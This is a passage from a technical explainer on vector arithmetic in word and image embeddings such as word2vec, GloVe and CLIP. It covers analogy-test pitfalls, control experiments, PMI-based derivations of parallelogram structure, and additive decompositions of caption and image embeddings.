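The earlier toy space, with coordinates for "car", "blue" and "red", shows how a search can succeed with the wrong difference vector. The source is again the blue car at (0.70, 0.70, 0.10). The gallery holds the red car at (0.70, 0.10, 0.70) and the red hydrant at (0.10, 0.10, 0.95), and the search excludes the source from its results. The true change from the blue car to the red car is (0, −0.60, 0.60).

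Suppose that the difference vector is (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). Its dot product with the true change is −0.12 + 0.12 = 0, so the two are perpendicular, and the vector does nothing to turn blue into red. The query is

(0.70, 0.70, 0.10) + (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) = (1.30, 0.90, 0.30)

The query's cosine similarity is 0.76 with the red car and 0.33 with the hydrant, so the search returns the red car. The table compares this query with three others. The last column is for a second blue car, at (0.75, 0.65, 0.10), which is not yet in the gallery.

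| Difference vector | Red car | Red hydrant | Second blue car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Perpendicular to the true change | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Reversed: add "blue", subtract "red" | 0.01 | −0.31 | 0.75 |
| Correct: subtract "blue", add "red" | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

When the gallery contains only the red car and the hydrant, the red car ranks first in every row, even when the arithmetic makes the query bluer, because it is the only car left. When the gallery also includes the second blue car, the red car ranks first only with the correct difference vector.

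### Parallel steps or separate groups?

One way around these problems is to skip the retrieval and measure the cosine between the steps themselves. But the steps can be fairly parallel even if the model hasn't encoded which capital belongs to which country. If all country names lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, every step from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the step from France to Beijing.

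Schluter imagines that words for nationalities, such as "Dane" and "Frenchman", form a tight group, and that we shuffle the vectors among them. The average similarity within the group stays the same, but the analogies no longer work. Training that only requires similar words to be close together does not favor the correct arrangement over the shuffled one.

Fournier and colleagues tested for this with the question set that Rogers and colleagues used, which has 40 relations of 50 word pairs each. For each relation, they computed the average cosine between the steps of the real pairs. They then mismatched the same words, such as France with Beijing, and paired words from unrelated classes, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs.

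Their *pairing consistency score* measures how well the cosines separate real pairs from wrong ones. It is the chance that two steps from real pairs are more parallel than two steps from wrongly paired words. A score of 0.5 means no difference, and 1 means perfect separation. These are the results for word2vec:

| Kind of relation | Cosine, real pairs | Cosine, wrongly paired | Cosine, unrelated classes | Pairing consistency |
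|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical endings | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.147 | 0.851 |
| Derived words (happy, unhappy) | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.120 | 0.679 |
| Facts (capitals, animal sounds) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.260 | 0.559 |
| Word meanings (synonyms, opposites) | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.093 | 0.539 |

For facts, the steps between unrelated classes were more parallel than the steps between pairs that are actually related. An average cosine of 0.2 is therefore weak evidence for a "capital of" direction, because most of it comes from the separation between countries and capitals as groups.

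The table also contains the best evidence against the critics' view, because steps for grammatical endings are far more parallel than chance or grouping would explain, and steps for derived words are moderately so. These regularities are real, although the cosines are too low for the arithmetic to reach the right word when the starting word is allowed as an answer. The standard test can also underrate a set of vectors. Numberbatch, which draws on a database of general knowledge, answered 36.0% of the grammatical-ending analogies correctly, compared with 68.6% for word2vec, but its pairing consistency on them was higher, at 0.924.

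A failed sum doesn't show that the information is missing either. Rogers and colleagues also tried training a classifier on examples of the target class, such as words for women, and then finding the member of that class closest to "king". This method raised GloVe's accuracy from 26.1% to 44.3%, and allowing the question's own words as answers made almost no difference to its accuracy.

The equivalent check for images compares the step from a blue car to a red car with the step from a blue mug to a red mug, then repeats the comparison with the pairs mixed up, so that one step runs from the blue car to the red mug. If the correctly paired steps are no more parallel than the mixed ones, the embeddings separate red things from blue things but don't have a consistent step for recolouring an object.

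Plots are poor evidence on this question. Papers often project the vectors onto two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the points vary most. Schluter notes that if the words form two groups, the resulting plane cuts through both. Lines from one group to the other then tend to look parallel whether or not the pairs match, and the same would happen in a plot of red and blue objects.

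### Examples, samples and judges

Rogers and colleagues show how much the result can depend on the choice of word pair. They added the difference between "reapply" and "apply" to "marry" in GloVe, and the result was "remarry". They then repeated the calculation with nine other pairs, including "tell" and "retell", and "adjust" and "readjust". All nine gave a wrong answer, such as "marries" or "fiancée", often by a small margin. A paper that reported only the first result would give the impression that GloVe has a reliable direction for "do it again".

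Images offer even more freedom to choose examples. In *A Visual Embedding for the Unsupervised Extraction of Abstract Semantics*, Garcia-Gasulla, Ayguadé and colleagues (2016) averaged the internal activity of an image classifier over the pictures in each of 1,000 classes. They hoped to find subtractions of the form a − b ≈ c, such as platypus − duck = beaver. There are about 997 million ways to choose the three classes. If one in a million looked sensible by accident, there would still be nearly a thousand examples to print. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues had no list of correct answers to test against and report that they got no meaningful results.

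Success on many pairs is much stronger evidence, if the researchers chose the pairs in advance. If a shortcut finds the right image 30% of the time, one success is unremarkable, but the shortcut would succeed on at least 40 of 50 independent pairs less than once in a billion tries. A large sample doesn't rule out a shortcut that works nearly every time, as the nearest neighbour did for plurals, so the baselines are still necessary.

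The test pairs should also be new to the method. If researchers calculate a "blue to red" step from cars and mugs, they should test it on other objects, such as shoes. They should choose the scaling factor on separate images too, as Couairon and colleagues did by splitting SIMAT in half.

A large sample usually requires an automatic judge, which adds its own errors. SIMAT's judge, OSCAR, compares the target caption with the objects that a separate detector finds in the image. It may be better at recognising a man and a horse than at telling whether the man is riding or leading the horse. If CLIP has the same weakness, OSCAR would accept some of CLIP's mistakes. OSCAR also selected the queries, so its errors affect both which queries are tested and how the answers are scored. Having people check a random sample of the accepted and rejected answers would show how much OSCAR's errors affect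 the results.

### Controls to look for

Each control below removes something the arithmetic should depend on. If the score barely changes, the original result is weak evidence for a consistent step.

| Control | What the researcher does | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | Search with the source image and no difference vector | The answer was just the source's nearest neighbour |
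| Text only | Search with "red" or the instruction, and no image | The added word was enough to find the answer |
| Random difference vector | Add a vector of the same length in a random direction | Any push of that size would have worked |
| Shuffled difference vector | Add a real text difference from the wrong pair, such as "green" minus "blue" | Moving away from "blue" was enough |
| Untrained encoder | Repeat the test on a network with random weights | The structure came from the images or the network's design, not from training |
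| Near-miss distractors | Put other blue cars and other red objects in the gallery | The gallery held no real alternatives |
| Direct measure of parallelism | Compare the steps for many objects with each other and with mixed-up pairs | The right image was close, but the steps were not consistent |

The size of the random vector matters. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) shows how to match it, in an experiment that removed a direction from a model's internal vectors. Removing the direction under study had a measured effect of 15.22 percentage points. The average effect for 20 random directions, each scaled to remove the same amount, was −1.88 points, and none came close to the effect of the studied direction.

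In retrieval, a random vector is an easy control to beat. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to every image embedding, so adding it gives much the same ranking as using the source alone. A shuffled difference is harder to beat. Fournier and colleagues found that differences between completely random words had an average cosine of zero with each other, but differences between words from unrelated classes had an average cosine of up to 0.26.

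Testing an untrained encoder guards against crediting training with a result that random weights can also produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, because of a statistical mistake, found "activity" that seemed to track human emotions. The paper describes similar results with neural networks, including a probe that could partly separate positive from negative film reviews using a language model with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that an automatic score for how well descriptions fit a model's features was similar for trained and random models.

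Random networks can pass such tests because they preserve much of their input. Two pictures that differ only in the colour of one object have different pixels where that object is, so a random network produces different outputs for them. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that untrained vision networks of many designs shared structure when given the same images, but that this structure was very different from the structure in trained networks.

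Comparing with an untrained model is most useful for claims about image embeddings alone. An untrained CLIP would fail the blue car query simply because it hasn't been trained to match text embeddings to image embeddings. But its image embeddings might still give a respectable probe score or R², so a trained model has to score clearly higher to support the claim.

Parallelism between concept directions can also be weak evidence about the model. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh measured it in the image embeddings of CLIP and other trained models (*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, 2026). Directions for a single concept, such as colour, had an average similarity of about 0.53 to 0.55, compared with 0.09 to 0.12 between directions for different concepts. An encoder with random weights showed the same pattern, although it separated the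 concepts less well.

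## Why would adding and subtracting vectors work at all?

The differences between the vectors of related words are sometimes far more parallel than chance would explain. Yet the losses that train word2vec and CLIP use only dot products between pairs of vectors, and don't include these differences. Most theories of embedding arithmetic therefore have two parts. The first gives the value of each dot product when training succeeds, and the second gives the conditions under which those values force four vectors to form a parallelogram.

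### What the dot products of word vectors measure

The central quantity is *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI. It compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

If "crown" appears near "king" eight times as often as chance predicts, their PMI is log 8, or about 2.1. Unrelated words have a PMI of 0, and words that appear together less often than chance predicts have a negative PMI.

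Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec's dot products approximate PMI. Most theories build on that result, including the one in *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019). Word2vec gives every word two vectors, w for the word itself and c for the word as a neighbour of others. For each real pair of neighbours in the text, the most common version makes k false pairs by drawing random words as neighbours. It then estimates the probability that a pair is real as 1/(1 + e^(−w·c)), so the odds are e^(w·c).

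Real pairs turn up at a rate of p(w, c) and false ones at a rate of k p(w) p(c). The best possible estimate of the odds is the ratio of these two rates. Taking logarithms gives

w · c = log [ p(w, c) / (k p(w) p(c)) ] = PMI(w, c) − log k

### From matching ratios to a parallelogram

Take any context word c and compare its dot products with "king" and "queen". The log k cancels, and so does the overall frequency of c:

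c · (king − queen) = log [ p(c | king) / p(c | queen) ]

The difference between two words' vectors records how much more often each possible neighbour appears near the first word than near the second. For example, "he" might be six times as common near "king" as near "queen", while "throne" might be about equally common near both.

Now suppose that these ratios are the same for "man" and "woman", whichever context word we pick. Then

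c · [(king − queen) − (man − woman)] = 0 for every c

If the context vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. Therefore king − queen = man − woman, which is the parallelogram. The developers of GloVe had conjectured that the parallelogram holds if and only if the ratios match for every word in the vocabulary. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proved this for word2vec vectors that fit PMI exactly.

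Real words don't meet that condition. For example, "bee" appears near "queen" far more often than near "king", but there is no such difference between "woman" and "man". A usable theory therefore has to describe the error as well as the ideal case.

Allen and Hospedales rearrange the analogy as a comparison of two pairs, {queen, man} and {king, woman}. One pair *paraphrases* the other if text that contains both words of the first pair has, on average, the same surrounding words as text that contains both words of the second. The gap between "queen" and king − man + woman is the sum of a paraphrase error, which measures how much these surrounding words differ, and errors that arise because the words within a pair don't occur independently of each other.

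The second kind of error partly cancels in an analogy if "king" and "woman" depend on each other about as much as "queen" and "man" do. It doesn't cancel in a plain sum such as man + royal ≈ king, where the log k also remains. So the theory predicts that adding one word and subtracting another is more accurate than addition alone. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that Allen and Hospedales give no systematic evidence that paraphrases behave this way in real text. Allen and Hospedales's main empirical illustration is a plot of the king and queen example, in which the combined error is smallest for "queen".

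### Why would the ratios match?

These proofs explain vector arithmetic by a pattern in the text, in which "king" and "queen" differ in the same way as "man" and "woman" across thousands of neighbouring words. They leave open what it is about language that produces this pattern.

*A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) derives the arithmetic from a model of how people produce text. In this model, the topic drifts at random through a space, and words whose vectors lie near the current topic are more likely to appear. If the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, their dot products approximate PMI. The even spread also keeps small mismatches in the ratios from spoiling the analogies.

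In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) reject the even spread because it would make every direction in the table of PMI values equally strong, while in Wikipedia the strengths vary widely. In their model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal, feminine or plural. How often two words occur together, relative to chance, is a product of one factor per attribute, and each factor depends only on the two words' values for that attribute.

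For example, suppose that, before other attributes have their effect, two words of the same gender occur together at 1.5 times the chance rate and two words of opposite gender at 0.5 times. Replacing "king" with "queen" then divides the co-occurrence rate with every masculine word by 3 and multiplies the rate with every feminine word by 3. Replacing "man" with "woman" changes the rates by the same ratios, because royalty contributes a separate factor that doesn't change. Taking the logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum with one term per attribute. For d attributes, d + 1 dimensions are enough to make every analogy exact.

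In a simulation with 12 attributes, analogies still worked very well after Korchinski and colleagues deleted 85% of the possible words and added random noise to the rest. Their model also explains an odd earlier finding, that "king" and "queen" keep their relation to "man" and "woman" even when a masculine word never appears beside its feminine counterpart in the training text. When they removed such pairs from Wikipedia's word co-occurrence counts, one relation at a time, accuracy hardly fell. A word's vector depends on how often it appears near each word in the vocabulary, so a single missing pair makes little difference.

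The model assumes that attributes act independently. It shows that independence would be enough to produce parallelograms, and that they still form under some departures from independence, but it doesn't show how independent attributes are in real language. Words with several senses, such as "bank", don't fit the model well, and neither do attributes that form hierarchies.

### What training reaches in practice

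The equation w · c = PMI − log k requires as many dimensions as there are independent patterns in the table of PMI values. As Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, point out, real models never have that many. The natural guess is that word2vec finds the closest fit to PMI that its dimensions allow. They tested this with 200 dimensions, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and the guess is badly wrong:

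| Word vectors | Google analogies answered correctly |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Closest fit to PMI | 8.4% |
| Closest fit to PMI, with negative values set to 0 | 50.6% |
| Closest fit to the alternative below | 66.3% |

PMI falls towards minus infinity for words that almost never occur together, and a least-squares fit spends most of its effort on those extreme values. The alternative comes from a simplified version of word2vec's loss that Karkada and colleagues could solve exactly. In its simplest form it is

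M(x, y) = 2 [p(x, y) − p(x) p(y)] / [p(x, y) + p(x) p(y)]

This is close to PMI for pairs that occur together about as often as chance predicts. For a pair that occurs together eight times as often as that, it is 1.6, compared with a PMI of 2.1. For a pair that never occurs together, it is −2, while PMI is negative infinity. So the PMI argument describes word2vec fairly well for ordinary pairs and poorly for very rare ones. Korchinski and colleagues avoided the infinite values in their Wikipedia tests by adding a small constant before taking the logarithm.

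Karkada and colleagues also showed mathematically that the simplified model learns one direction at a time, starting with the strongest. The first three correspond to biography, government and geography, and word2vec's first three are much the same. The vector step for a relation, such as the one between "went" and "going", combines a few of the strong directions with a lot of noise rather than following a single direction. Directions learned late in training tend to add more noise than signal.

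More noise does not necessarily lower the analogy score. With more dimensions, the words also lie further apart, so "Tokyo" can remain the nearest word to Japan + Paris − France even as the parallelogram becomes less exact.

### The same argument for images and captions

Kiros and colleagues derived the blue car query by assuming a text encoder that adds up word vectors. The PMI argument assumes nothing about the encoder and depends only on how well the model has minimised its loss.

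CLIP's loss compares one caption t with N images, of which one is the true match. Each image is equally likely to be the match before anyone looks at it. The true match is a draw from p(x | t), the distribution of images that come with that caption, while the others are draws from p(x), the distribution of images in general. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given image is the match is proportional to p(x | t)/p(x). The loss is lowest when the model's own probabilities, which are proportional to exp(similarity/τ), agree with this:

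similarity(x, t) / τ = log [ p(x | t) / p(x) ] + constant

That half of the loss would allow a different constant for each caption, but the other half, which picks a caption for each image, rules this out. The right-hand side is the PMI of the image and the caption, plus the constant. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) state this result for very large batches in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*.

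Subtracting one caption's score from another's removes both p(x) and the constant:

x · (red car − blue car) / τ = log [ p(x | "red car") / p(x | "blue car") ]

So the step from "blue car" to "red car" captures the ratio of each image's probability under the second caption to its probability under the first. The step from "blue bus" to "red bus" is the same if, for every image, the bus captions give the same ratio as the car captions. As with words, the proof also requires the image embeddings to span the space. Otherwise the two steps could differ in a direction perpendicular to every image embedding.

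### A case that works and a case that fails

The example below uses invented numbers for a collection of four equally common photographs. Each number is the probability of a photograph given a caption, calculated by multiplying a colour factor (0.9 for a match, 0.1 otherwise) by an object factor (0.8 for a match, 0.2 otherwise).

| Photograph | "red car" | "blue car" | Ratio | "red bus" | "blue bus" | Ratio |
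|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 0.72 | 0.08 | 9 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 9 |
| Blue car | 0.08 | 0.72 | 1/9 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 1/9 |
| Red bus | 0.18 | 0.02 | 9 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Blue bus | 0.02 | 0.18 | 1/9 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 1/9 |

The two ratios agree in every row, so the steps are equal. Adding vectors adds log probabilities, which is the same as multiplying probabilities, so "blue bus" − "blue car" + "red car" is the "blue bus" column multiplied by the first ratio column. The result is 0.18, 0.02, 0.72 and 0.08, which is exactly the "red bus" column.

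Now take "red" and "white" with wine and hair. Red wine is dark purple and red hair is orange, while white wine is pale yellow and white hair is closer to grey. In this second set of invented numbers, a caption about hair gives no guidance on the colour of wine, and the reverse:

| Photograph | "red wine" | "white wine" | Ratio | "red hair" | "white hair" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple wine | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
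| Yellow wine | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1/8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Orange hair | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 |
| Grey hair | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1/8 |

The query "white wine" − "white hair" + "red hair" should find the purple wine. Multiplying the "white wine" column by the last ratio column gives 0.10 for the purple wine, 0.80 for the yellow wine, 0.40 for the orange hair and about 0.006 for the grey hair, so the search returns the yellow wine it started from. Doubling the step doesn't help, because it raises the orange hair to 3.2 and leaves the scores of both wines unchanged. No scaling factor above zero ranks the purple wine first.

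Both captions in this example contain the word "red", but the arithmetic could fail even if a model embedded all four captions perfectly, because what the colour word implies about the picture depends on the object. Real pairs of captions probably fall somewhere between the two tables, since even red wine and red hair have something in common that white wine and white hair lack.

In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) show that text embeddings are exactly a sum of a colour vector and an object vector if and only if the caption's colour word and object word are independent given the image. Under this condition, someone who mistakes a red car for a bus is just as likely to write "red" as someone who recognises the car.

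Their proof equates the dot product with log p(x, t), whereas the argument above gives PMI, which also divides by how common the caption is. If "red bus" is an unusually common phrase, PMI contains an extra interaction between the two words. But that interaction is the same for every image, so it doesn't change how a text query ranks the images.

Exact independence is a strong condition, but Trager and colleagues also prove a weaker result that doesn't require it. Suppose the most probable colour word for an image doesn't depend on the object word paired with it, and the most probable object word doesn't depend on the colour word. Then the nearest additive approximation of the caption embeddings gives that image the same label as the original embeddings do. This condition is plausible for most photographs of cars and buses, which helps explain why embeddings that aren't quite additive can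 still give useful results.

Trager and colleagues give "green house" as an example of an interaction. When the prompt contains that phrase, the meaning of "green" in the encoder's output depends on "house". They averaged the embeddings of "green" paired with several different objects and added the average to a vector for "house". An image generator then produced houses that were green in colour. These were a few sample pictures and not a test, though they were not selected by hand.

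### What the derivation says about an edited image

The blue car query adds a text difference to an image embedding, which the argument covers only in part. For a candidate image y, the query's dot product splits in two:

y · [x + λ(red − blue)] = y · x + λτ log [ p(y | "red") / p(y | "blue") ]

At the optimum, the second term favours images that are more probable under "red" than under "blue". The first term is a similarity between two images, which CLIP's loss never computes. The derivation doesn't guarantee that y · x is high for two cars of different colours, or that it falls by a suitable amount when the object changes.

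The formula suggests why the scaling factor matters so much. With λ = 1, a candidate that is nine times as probable under "red" gains 0.22 from the second term at τ = 0.1, but only 0.022 at τ = 0.01. If CLIP's temperature ended near its lower limit of 0.01, the similarity between images would easily outweigh such a small gain. This may partly explain why, on SIMAT, CLIP did much better at λ = 3 than at λ = 1, while the version retrained at τ = 0.1 did well at λ = 1.

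### When the assumptions fail

**Enough dimensions.** With d dimensions, a table of image-caption scores can contain at most d + 1 independent patterns, including the constant. Uesaka and colleagues note that fitting PMI exactly would take roughly as many dimensions as there are distinct items in the data. Some of CLIP's similarities must therefore differ from their ideal values.

A shortage of dimensions doesn't necessarily harm the arithmetic. Captions that combine 10 colours with 100 objects could need up to 1,000 dimensions if each caption had its own direction. If each caption is the sum of a colour and an object, 109 are enough: 9 for differences between colours, 99 for differences between objects and 1 for the average. A model short of dimensions might save many of them by reusing one step for "red" across all objects. The word2vec results also suggest this, since the strongest directions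 carried most of the signal. But a shortage also forces the model to drop rare distinctions, and the derivation doesn't determine which ones.

**Training near the optimum.** Uesaka and colleagues prove that if every score is within Δ of its ideal value, the loss of a classifier built on the embeddings increases by at most 2Δ. A parallelogram involves four captions, so its error can reach 4Δ for a given image. In the car example, the effect of changing the colour was log 9, or about 2.2, so a Δ of 0.5, which allows an error of 2, could nearly cancel it.

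The errors are also likely to be large in some of the score differences that the parallelogram depends on, such as the difference between "red bus" and "blue bus" for a photograph of a car. Both are poor captions that get very little probability, so the loss barely changes if the model scores one too high relative to the other. Word vectors have a similar weakness. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that word2vec's dot products differ more from PMI for rarer pairs of words.

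CLIP's vectors have unit length, so its similarities are cosines, and dividing them by the temperature τ gives scores between −1/τ and 1/τ. At τ = 0.01, that range allows almost any ratio between an image's probabilities under two captions. At τ = 1, an image could be at most e², or about 7.4, times as probable under one caption as under another. The scores are finite at any temperature, so they cannot represent a PMI of minus infinity, which is the value for a caption that could never accompany an image.

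If four vectors of length 1 form a parallelogram, it has to be a rectangle, because its corners lie on a circle. Exact additivity is therefore possible on a sphere only if the attributes have perpendicular directions, with the colour step perpendicular to the object step. This fits the nearly perpendicular directions that Uselis, Dittadi and Oh measured in CLIP, although random weights gave a similar pattern.

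### Regularities of the data

Every probability in these derivations is a frequency in the training data. If photographs captioned "red car" show sports cars more often than those captioned "blue car", the step from blue to red will favour sports cars. Longer training or more dimensions would only make the embeddings reproduce this tendency more accurately.

A relation can also be regular in the world but not in the vectors. Countries have currencies much as they have capitals, but in tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues, vector arithmetic gave the correct answer to 95.4% of questions about the capitals of well-known countries and 9.2% of those about currencies. The median country-capital pair appeared together 3,436.5 times in Wikipedia, compared with 19 times for the median country-currency pair. Factors other than frequency also matter, because adjective-superlative pairs had a median of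 about 100 and still scored 75.7%. The currency relation is also less regular to begin with, because several countries share the name of a currency.

When Trager and colleagues plotted CLIP's embeddings of captions that began with either "a photo of a" or "a picture of a", they found that swapping one opening for the other shifted the embedding by a roughly consistent step. This step was shorter than the steps from changing what the caption named, as we would expect if the choice of opening depends very little on the image.

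## How much of an embedding is a sum of separate attributes?

Real captions and photographs rarely meet the conditions for exact parallelograms, but their embeddings may still be close to a sum of separate attributes. Researchers can measure how close without searching a gallery. They embed every combination of the attributes, average the embeddings that share an attribute value, add the averages for each combination, and compare the sum with that combination's real embedding.

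### Averaging over a grid

The table gives invented embeddings, each with two coordinates, for two colours and two objects. The averages are at the edges.

| | Car | Bus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (7, 7) | (1, 5) | (4, 6) |
| Blue | (7, 1) | (1, 3) | (4, 2) |
| Average | (7, 4) | (1, 4) | (4, 4) |

The vector for a value is that value's average minus the overall average. "Red" is (4, 6) − (4, 4) = (0, 2), and "car" is (7, 4) − (4, 4) = (3, 0). The *additive decomposition* of the red car is then

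overall average + red + car = (4, 4) + (0, 2) + (3, 0) = (7, 6)

The real embedding is (7, 7), so the error is (0, 1). The other three errors also have length 1. The squared errors total 4, and the squared distances of the four embeddings from the overall average total 56, so R² = 1 − 4/56, or about 0.93.

The R² is high even though going from blue to red adds (0, 6) to a car but only (0, 2) to a bus. These uneven colour steps barely lower it because most of the variance comes from the distance between cars and buses.

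The error for the red car can also be written as

(red car − blue car − red bus + blue bus) / 4 = (0, 1)

which is a quarter of the difference between the colour step for cars and the colour step for buses. Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, call this the interaction component. They show that any grid of embeddings splits in exactly one way into an overall average, a part for each attribute, and interactions. The four points form a parallelogram exactly when the interaction is zero.

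Trager and colleagues proved in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) that no other colour and object vectors give a smaller total squared error than these averages.

The size of the grid affects what an R² means. In the earlier example, four images that each had their own coordinate still had an R² of two thirds. In general, if every combination has its own perpendicular direction, a grid of m colours and n objects has

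R² = (m + n − 2) / (mn − 1)

This gives 0.18 for a ten-by-ten grid and 0.11 for a ten-by-hundred grid. An R² of 0.6 is therefore strong evidence on a large grid but weak evidence on a tiny one.

### Ideal words

In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager and colleagues applied the method to CLIP's text embeddings and called the resulting vectors *ideal words*. To find the ideal word for "green", they averaged the embeddings of captions that pair "green" with each object, then subtracted the average embedding of all the captions.

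The result differs from the embedding of the single word "green". CLIP treats a single word as a complete caption, so its embedding also contains whatever captions have in common. The ideal word keeps only what "green" changes compared with the other colours in the grid. The ideal words for all the colours add up to zero, so in a grid with only red and green, the ideal word for "green" is the negative of the one for "red". Adding blue to the grid changes the ideal word for "green".

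Trager and colleagues tested ideal words on two collections of photographs. MIT-States pairs adjectives with nouns, as in "rusty bucket", and UT-Zappos pairs materials with types of shoe. Labeling an MIT-States photograph with CLIP ordinarily means comparing it with a caption for each of the 28,175 possible pairs. Ideal words need only 360 vectors, one for each adjective and each noun. The table also includes separate captions for the adjective and the noun, such as "image of a rusty object" and "image of a bucket".

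| Collection | Text vectors | Whole pair right | Attribute right | Object right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | Caption for each pair | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% |
| MIT-States | Separate captions | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% |
| MIT-States | Ideal words | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% |
| UT-Zappos | Caption for each pair | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| UT-Zappos | Separate captions | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
| UT-Zappos | Ideal words | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

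On MIT-States, the ideal words did better than the full captions they came from. Averaging removed only the interaction between adjective and noun, so on balance that interaction was making the labels worse. Many of the 28,175 pairs are odd combinations that CLIP has probably rarely seen, and their interactions may be mostly noise. On shoes, removing the interaction lowered accuracy for whole pairs, so there it contained useful information.

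Averaging can also remove an unwanted attribute. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, CLIP tends to confuse the type of bird with the background. Trager and colleagues combined each bird caption with captions for land and water backgrounds, then averaged over the backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 45.3% to 64.6%. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, averaging over gender raised the worst group's accuracy from 72.8% to 83.9% but lowered average accuracy from 87.6% to 85.5%.

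A third test came closer to the blue car query. The task was to find a photograph of one particular garment in a described situation, given five example photographs of the garment. For a shirt, the query was

text "a person wearing a shirt sitting on a couch" − average image of shirts + average image of this shirt

This scored 37.0 on a scale where 100 means the right photograph always comes first. PALAVRA, a method that trains a new word for each garment, scored 28.4. Without the subtraction, the arithmetic scored only 22.1. Much of the success here comes from the subtraction, which the plain sums in the earlier comparison on *MA-CIR* did not include.

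None of these tests gives an R², and a rough approximation is often enough to get the right label. Captions also have an advantage over images in tests of additivity because they can share words. "A red car" and "a red bus" both contain "red", and an encoder could produce partly additive embeddings just by processing that word the same way in both. Trager and colleagues plotted one set without shared words (king, queen, man, woman, boy and girl) and found roughly parallel edges, but a three-dimensional plot is weak evidence of additivity.

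### Photographs on a curved surface

Photographs make the averaging harder. A photograph of a red car also shows a road, a driver or a cloudy sky, and some combinations, such as blue apples, may not appear in the collection. CLIP's embeddings also have length 1, so they lie on a sphere, but the average of several points on a sphere lies inside it.

Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *Not Only Text*, adapted the method to all three problems. They average over several photographs of each combination, giving more weight to those that CLIP scores as a good match for the caption. When some combinations are missing, they average over the rest. As long as each colour and each object appears in at least one photograph, the sums provide a vector for every pair, including pairs with no photographs.

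To deal with the sphere, they do the averaging on a flat map of it. They first find the central point μ, which has the smallest total squared distance to the embeddings, measured along the surface. Each embedding then becomes a vector on the plane that touches the sphere at μ. The vector points from μ towards the embedding, and its length is the angle between the two. A map of the Earth centred on one city works the same way, with correct distances from that city but distorted distances between remote places.

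On the plane, they compute averages and add them as before. If v is the sum of the vectors for "red" and "car", they return it to the sphere with

embedding = cos(‖v‖) μ + sin(‖v‖) v/‖v‖

This allows more kinds of additive structure than ordinary addition does, because the colour and object steps no longer have to be perpendicular for the results to lie on the sphere.

The map should matter more for embeddings far from the centre. In the celebrity photographs, image embeddings lay up to 66° from their centre, compared with 25° for the captions. This may partly explain why Berasi and colleagues found ordinary sums inadequate for images, although they work fairly well for text.

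The supplement to *Not Only Text* compares the image sums with CLIP's ordinary captions. Here the candidate labels include only pairs that occur in the dataset, so the scores are higher than Trager and colleagues'. The last column, AUC, combines accuracy on pairs that appeared in the training photographs with accuracy on pairs that didn't, across all trade-offs between the two.

| Collection | Method | Attribute right | Object right | AUC |
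|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT-Zappos | CLIP captions | 24.1% | 58.3% | 4.4 |
| UT-Zappos | Image sums | 36.3% | 64.1% | 13.9 |
| MIT-States | CLIP captions | 33.0% | 52.1% | 11.1 |
| MIT-States | Image sums | 28.1% | 45.3% | 8.6 |

The image sums did much better than the captions on shoes and somewhat worse on MIT-States. They had the advantage of being built from labelled photographs, about 23,000 of shoes and 30,000 from MIT-States, while the captions used none. The gain on shoes may therefore come from those labelled examples rather than from additive structure.

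Comparing the curved method with ordinary averaging is fairer, since both use the same photographs. Berasi and colleagues made this comparison with MERU, a model whose embeddings lie on a surface that curves the opposite way from a sphere. The curved method's AUC was 4.7 on shoes and 3.3 on MIT-States, compared with 0.7 and 1.4 for ordinary averaging. They report that the curved method also labels combinations better than ordinary averaging for CLIP.

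The average embedding for an attribute also includes whatever usually appears with that attribute in the photographs. When Berasi and colleagues used an image generator to turn their sums into pictures, the vector for "boat" appeared to add water, even when combined with "desert".

In *Compositionality with Primitives*, Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026) extended the method to DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions. They compared each test image separately with the attribute vector and the object vector, then added the two scores. This was enough to recognise unseen combinations, so this kind of structure doesn't require language.

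In ordinary vector arithmetic, though,

x · (red + car) = x · red + x · car

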